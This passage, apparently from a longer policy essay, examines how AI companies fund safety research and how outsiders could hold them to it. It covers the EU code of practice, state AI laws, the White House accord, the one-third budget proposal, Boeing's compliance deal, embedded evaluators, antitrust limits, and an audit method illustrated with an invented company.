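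A safety review before training comes earlier than one before release, but it has to rely on less evidence. OpenAI found a workable compromise in August. Before restarting its largest training job, it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards held. A company could make this a standing rule and require a new review after each fixed increase in training compute. The safety team would then know roughly when each review would come, and the capability researchers would have a reason to help it prepare.

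## Outside enforcement and auditing

A company that sets its own gates and spending floors can also remove them, and it has the most reason to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. Outsiders can hold both companies to the same rules, or check how each one uses its chips and staff. So far, lawmakers have regulated procedures much more than resources.

### What rivalry does to a promise

In a hypothetical example, two evenly matched AI companies have each promised a tenth of their research compute to safety. The table gives the first company's invented weekly profits in millions of dollars.

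| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps its promise | 100 | 80 |
| First company breaks its promise | 115 | 95 |

The first company earns $15 million a week more by breaking its promise, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both break their promises and earn $95 million each, less than if both had kept them. Both would gain from a binding rule if the expected penalty for breaking it were more than $15 million a week. If an auditor catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than $30 million for each week of cheating.

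The table assumes that a company loses no staff or customers when it breaks a promise. Anthropic's strategy depends on the opposite assumption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of how this works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

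That may well happen with practices recruits can see, such as a published policy. Recruits can't see how many chips the alignment team got last quarter, so a company can cut that number without losing candidates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. He would rather have governments change the incentives than let the industry regulate itself.

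### What the laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Measure 8.2 of the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits a company's management to oversee the resources of the people responsible for severe risks. It lists staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts "appropriate" to the risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks, and gives no percentage.

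An appendix makes more specific recommendations for the teams that test models. It says they should have enough compute for long test runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineers to fix faults that make a model look less capable than it is. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and says outside testers should also get adequate resources.

The code is weaker on long-term alignment research. It covers risks from models a company is developing or selling and encourages progress in safety methods, but a company could meet all the testing provisions while spending almost nothing on controlling future systems.

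Companies must also record the key decisions in their risk management and show these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could reasonably argue that refusing to provide chips for a safety test is such a decision. The Commission could begin to demand information, inspect models and order recalls on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

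The regulator is also short of staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They wrote that existing staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape expectations well beyond Europe, which would happen mostly through imitation.

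California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates procedures. A developer of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law sets no minimum for safety compute or staff. But because a company must follow its own framework, the state's attorney general could probably enforce a compute minimum written into it. Including one is the easiest way for a company to make its promise legally binding, which also gives a cautious lawyer good reason to leave it out. The company can later change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

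The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. In the two-company example, a penalty that small would not change anyone's decision, although a public finding of a violation might hurt a company more than the fine.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require developers to publish frameworks, and proposes that federal law add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. This would give outsiders more information, but it too would not require companies to give their safety teams a particular amount of compute, staff or money.

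Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, but an audit covers only the rules the auditor is checking. If a company's framework doesn't commit it to giving its safety researchers chips, the company can pass the audit even if they have none.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, "empower an internal team" to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The accord doesn't specify how many people or chips the internal team should get. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "police yourselves"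 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The board committee could still help. Its members will hear from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and they are free to ask each quarter what the safety teams requested and received.

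| Text | Does it reach resources? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Yes, but only "appropriate" or "adequate" amounts | Risk assessment, testing, records |
| California SB 53 | Only if a company puts resources in its framework | A published framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if a company puts resources in its framework | Much the same as California |
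| Illinois SB 315 | Only as far as the rules being audited do | Audits |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, outside checks, a board committee |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally and to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of those risks, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

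### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal to regulate how much companies spend on safety dates from October 2023. Western and Chinese scientists at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues asked the same of major technology companies and public funders.

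"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, while companies were spending heavily on making models more capable. It listed unsolved problems, such as overseeing systems that outperform people and finding out what goes on inside a model, and argued that they should receive funding comparable to that for capability. There is also an economic argument that a company left to itself will spend too little on research that mostly benefits outsiders.

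Giving safety research a third of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and its own use of Claude would have taken about $2 billion in the first half of 2026. If the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week in July was typical, safety research got about $360 million, so a third would have been more than five times as much.

One objection is that safety teams couldn't spend the money well. Only a limited number of people can design a good alignment experiment, and a team that suddenly gets five times the chips will run some pointless ones. This is a good argument for phasing the increase in over a few years, but a weaker one against the target itself, since companies have trained new capability researchers quickly when they wanted them.

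A company could also meet the one-third target by relabelling other work as safety. In the invented budget earlier, safety research got 6 percent of the company's research compute, but the company could have reported 42 percent without reallocating any compute.

The hardest objection to answer is competition between companies. A company that raised safety from 6 percent of its research compute to a third would have 29 percent less for everything else. If its compute grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, about 4.5-fold in a year, it would make up the loss in a little under three months. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that did this alone could lose its whole lead, but none would lose its place if they all did it.

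Neither text bases the third on an estimate of what the research would cost, and later proposals have mostly kept the principle but changed the number. The Dialogues, meeting in Venice in September 2024, asked for international safety funds worth "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending. The 2026 proposal for 25 percent takes effect only once models reach a set capability score. Fist and colleagues, whose plan for redirecting resources also takes effect only at a threshold, aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, and they want measures that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. A flat third fails that test because companies would have to spend the money from the first day. No leading AI company has publicly adopted the one-third figure.

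### Boeing's required safety spending

American prosecutors have made a company promise to spend a fixed sum on safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. Under a 2021 agreement that suspended the prosecution, Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million and set aside $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Boeing also promised to improve its compliance programme, but the agreement set no minimum budget for it and required no outside monitor.

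On January 5, 2024, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety over three years, and to accept an independent monitor.

A judge rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government would choose the monitor. The replacement deal, in May 2025, kept the $455 million but dropped the guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant that Boeing would hire. The judge dismissed the case that November but wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability the flying public needed.

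The required spending is about $152 million a year, or 0.2 percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Whether it has made aircraft safer is too early to tell and will be hard to tell later, because Boeing would have spent something on these programmes anyway. As with a reserve of chips, the useful figure is how much the requirement increased total spending on them.

The Federal Aviation Administration had more leverage over Boeing. After the blowout, it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, and in October 2025, after safety reviews, it raised the cap to 42. If each aircraft brings in $50 million, an assumed figure, the extra four would add $200 million a month in revenue, more than the agreement requires Boeing to spend in a year. The cap limited production only once Boeing could build 38 a month, which it couldn't for much of 2024. Once it could, its managers had a commercial reason to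 satisfy the inspectors, as in the earlier example of a release that waits for a safety check.

### Evaluators inside the company

Boeing's monitor would have worked from inside the company, and in September 2026 Amodei proposed something similar for AI. Outside evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This is a fairly good example of the race to the top, and it helps that anyone can see whether a company has made the commitment.

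An embedded evaluator could answer many questions about resources that outsiders can't, because she could read the compute scheduler's logs, sit in on budget meetings and informally ask researchers why an experiment had stopped. But staff will speak less freely if they fear for their jobs, so OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers is relevant here too.

Critics doubt that such evaluators would be independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish the terms, the arrangement is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". The EU code usefully defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company. An evaluator whose organisation depends on one company's fees would not meet that definition. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, as would a rule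 that a company can't remove an evaluator without telling the regulator.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, wants to make this access compulsory. He writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong. Mathur lists five principles in his proposal for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
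- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- A much stronger model can't help to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
- Companies can't train or deploy models past set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

None of the five reserves chips or people for safety. They would move resources by delaying valuable work. The power to block internal use would cover dangers that a check before release misses. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, so Amodei wants the law to require one four to six times as long. Part of the difference may be how long he thinks his company can wait while its rivals do nothing.

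Mowshowitz reports that Amodei presents the five as a minimum. Some critics consider that minimum far too low. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

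### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could escape the trap in the two-company example by agreeing to keep their promises, but in the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly promised to delay new models or cap capability research, a court could treat the promise as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. Joint technical standards are easier to defend, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A joint minimum for safety research falls between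 a bidding ban and a technical standard, since it is a kind of standard but takes chips away from the products on which the companies compete.

Amodei wants the government to help companies coordinate, with waivers from antitrust rules. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest, but antitrust law exists partly to protect small rivals.

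Companies have several options that need no antitrust exemption. Each can make its own public commitment, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with embedded evaluators. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. They can also lobby for a law that binds everyone, which doesn't require them to agree with each other. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement to slow down, but it gives companies little reason not to publish how much compute safety research gets.

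### How to audit a declared priority

An auditor who wants to know whether safety has priority should look at what happened when compute, staff or money ran short, because a quarter with enough for every team reveals little about which team comes first. The auditor needs at least a year of raw records rather than a summary prepared for the audit, which will already reflect someone's choices about what counts.

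| Record | What to work out | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas and actual chip-hours | Safety's share of all research compute used | The quota holds while use falls |
| Requests for extra compute, including refusals | Approval rates for safety and capability requests of similar size | Safety's rate falls further, or its researchers stop asking |
| Scheduler logs | Typical waits for jobs of similar size | Safety's wait grows more |
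| Staff transfers | Days on loan and promised return dates | Safety staff come back late, others on time |
| Vacancies | How long posts stay open | Safety posts stay frozen after capability hiring resumes |
| Overrides | Who waived a test or suspended a reserve, and why | Waivers cluster just before launches |

The auditor should pick the crunches before looking at any safety figures, or it will be tempting to pick the worst weeks. Suitable events include a rival's major release, a late delivery of chips, a "code red", and the last six weeks before a launch. For each one, she compares the eight weeks before with the eight weeks after, for safety teams and for capability teams of about the same size:

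(safety after − safety before) − (capability after − capability before)

Suppose managers approved 60 percent of requests from both the safety and capability groups before a rival's release, then 30 percent of safety's and 50 percent of capability's afterwards. Safety's approval rate fell by 30 percentage points and capability's by 10, so the result is −30 − (−10), or −20 percentage points. If both rates had fallen to 30 percent, the result would be zero, and the auditor would have found a shortage but no sign that safety ranked lower.

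One crunch seldom provides enough data to distinguish a real drop in approvals from chance. If safety researchers made 20 requests in each period and approvals fell from 12 to 6, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Pooling data from four or five crunches gives a much firmer answer.

The auditor should also talk to the researchers, because the records leave out experiments that nobody bothered to propose. She should ask the managers to explain each bad sign. If they refused the safety requests because the proposals were poor, they should be able to produce reviews written at the time.

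### Four quarters at an invented company

Northlight, an invented company, announces that 10 percent of its research compute will go to safety research. It reports 10 percent in every quarter of the year. Compute is measured in arbitrary units.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Rented chips left out of the report | 0 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
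| Reported research compute | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Safety quota | 100 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Instruction training counted in the quota | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Quota lent to product launches | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Left for safety research | 100 | 90 | 65 | 60 |
| Declared share | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Real share | 10% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 3% |

Northlight keeps its promise in the first quarter. In the second, a manager moves a project that trains models to follow instructions into the safety budget, arguing that a model that doesn't follow them could be dangerous. Early in the third quarter, a rival releases a much better model. Northlight rents chips in a hurry and leaves them out of its report because the lease is short. The launch team also borrows some of the safety quota. In the fourth quarter, the company does all of this again on a larger scale.

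Over the year, compute for Northlight's safety research falls by 40 percent, while compute for the rest of its research more than doubles. Nobody announces a cut, and the reason for each decision seems reasonable at the time.

Other records changed too:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requests approved | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 12 |
| Capability requests approved | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
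| Typical wait, safety jobs | 1 day | 1 day | 4 days | 6 days |
| Typical wait, similar capability jobs | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 2 days |
| Safety staff on loan, out of 40 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Open safety posts | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

An auditor who looked only at quotas would pass Northlight all year. She could find the rented chips by checking supplier invoices, the instruction training by sampling job descriptions, and the lending by reading the scheduler's logs. Safety jobs were waiting four days when Northlight lent the chips, so it could not fairly claim that the safety team had no use for them.

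Researchers make only 12 safety requests in the fourth quarter because experience has discouraged them from asking. The approval rate rises slightly, from 30 to 33 percent, which an auditor could mistake for a recovery without checking the number of requests.

The model clause given earlier, which counts rented chips and excludes instruction training, would have exposed most of this. If lent hours had counted as unused, Northlight would have had to report 7.5 percent in the second quarter and make up the shortfall in the third, when the rival's release made that hardest.

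### What scorecards can show

People without access to such records often turn to public scorecards. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. For its July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

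A scorecard like this is good evidence of whether a company has published a safety framework, lets outsiders test its models or has a whistleblower policy. It also makes those practices visible to recruits and journalists, and a race to the top depends on that visibility. But it is poor evidence of how a company divides its chips. Northlight could score well for publishing a compute commitment and reporting on it every quarter, while a more secretive company that actually devoted 10 percent of its compute to safety would score worse.

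Published policies also do not show how a company will behave under pressure. In 2025, OpenAI was the only company the index credited with publishing its whistleblowing policy in full. Nobody could have predicted from that policy how OpenAI would handle its dispute with three safety researchers the following year.

Outsiders can learn more by comparing editions than by reading one grade. When a company stops answering a question, drops a figure or widens a definition, a journalist or board member can ask what changed. They could ask Northlight, for example, why its reported research compute stayed at 1,200 units in the third quarter, when it had just told investors that it was renting every chip it could find.
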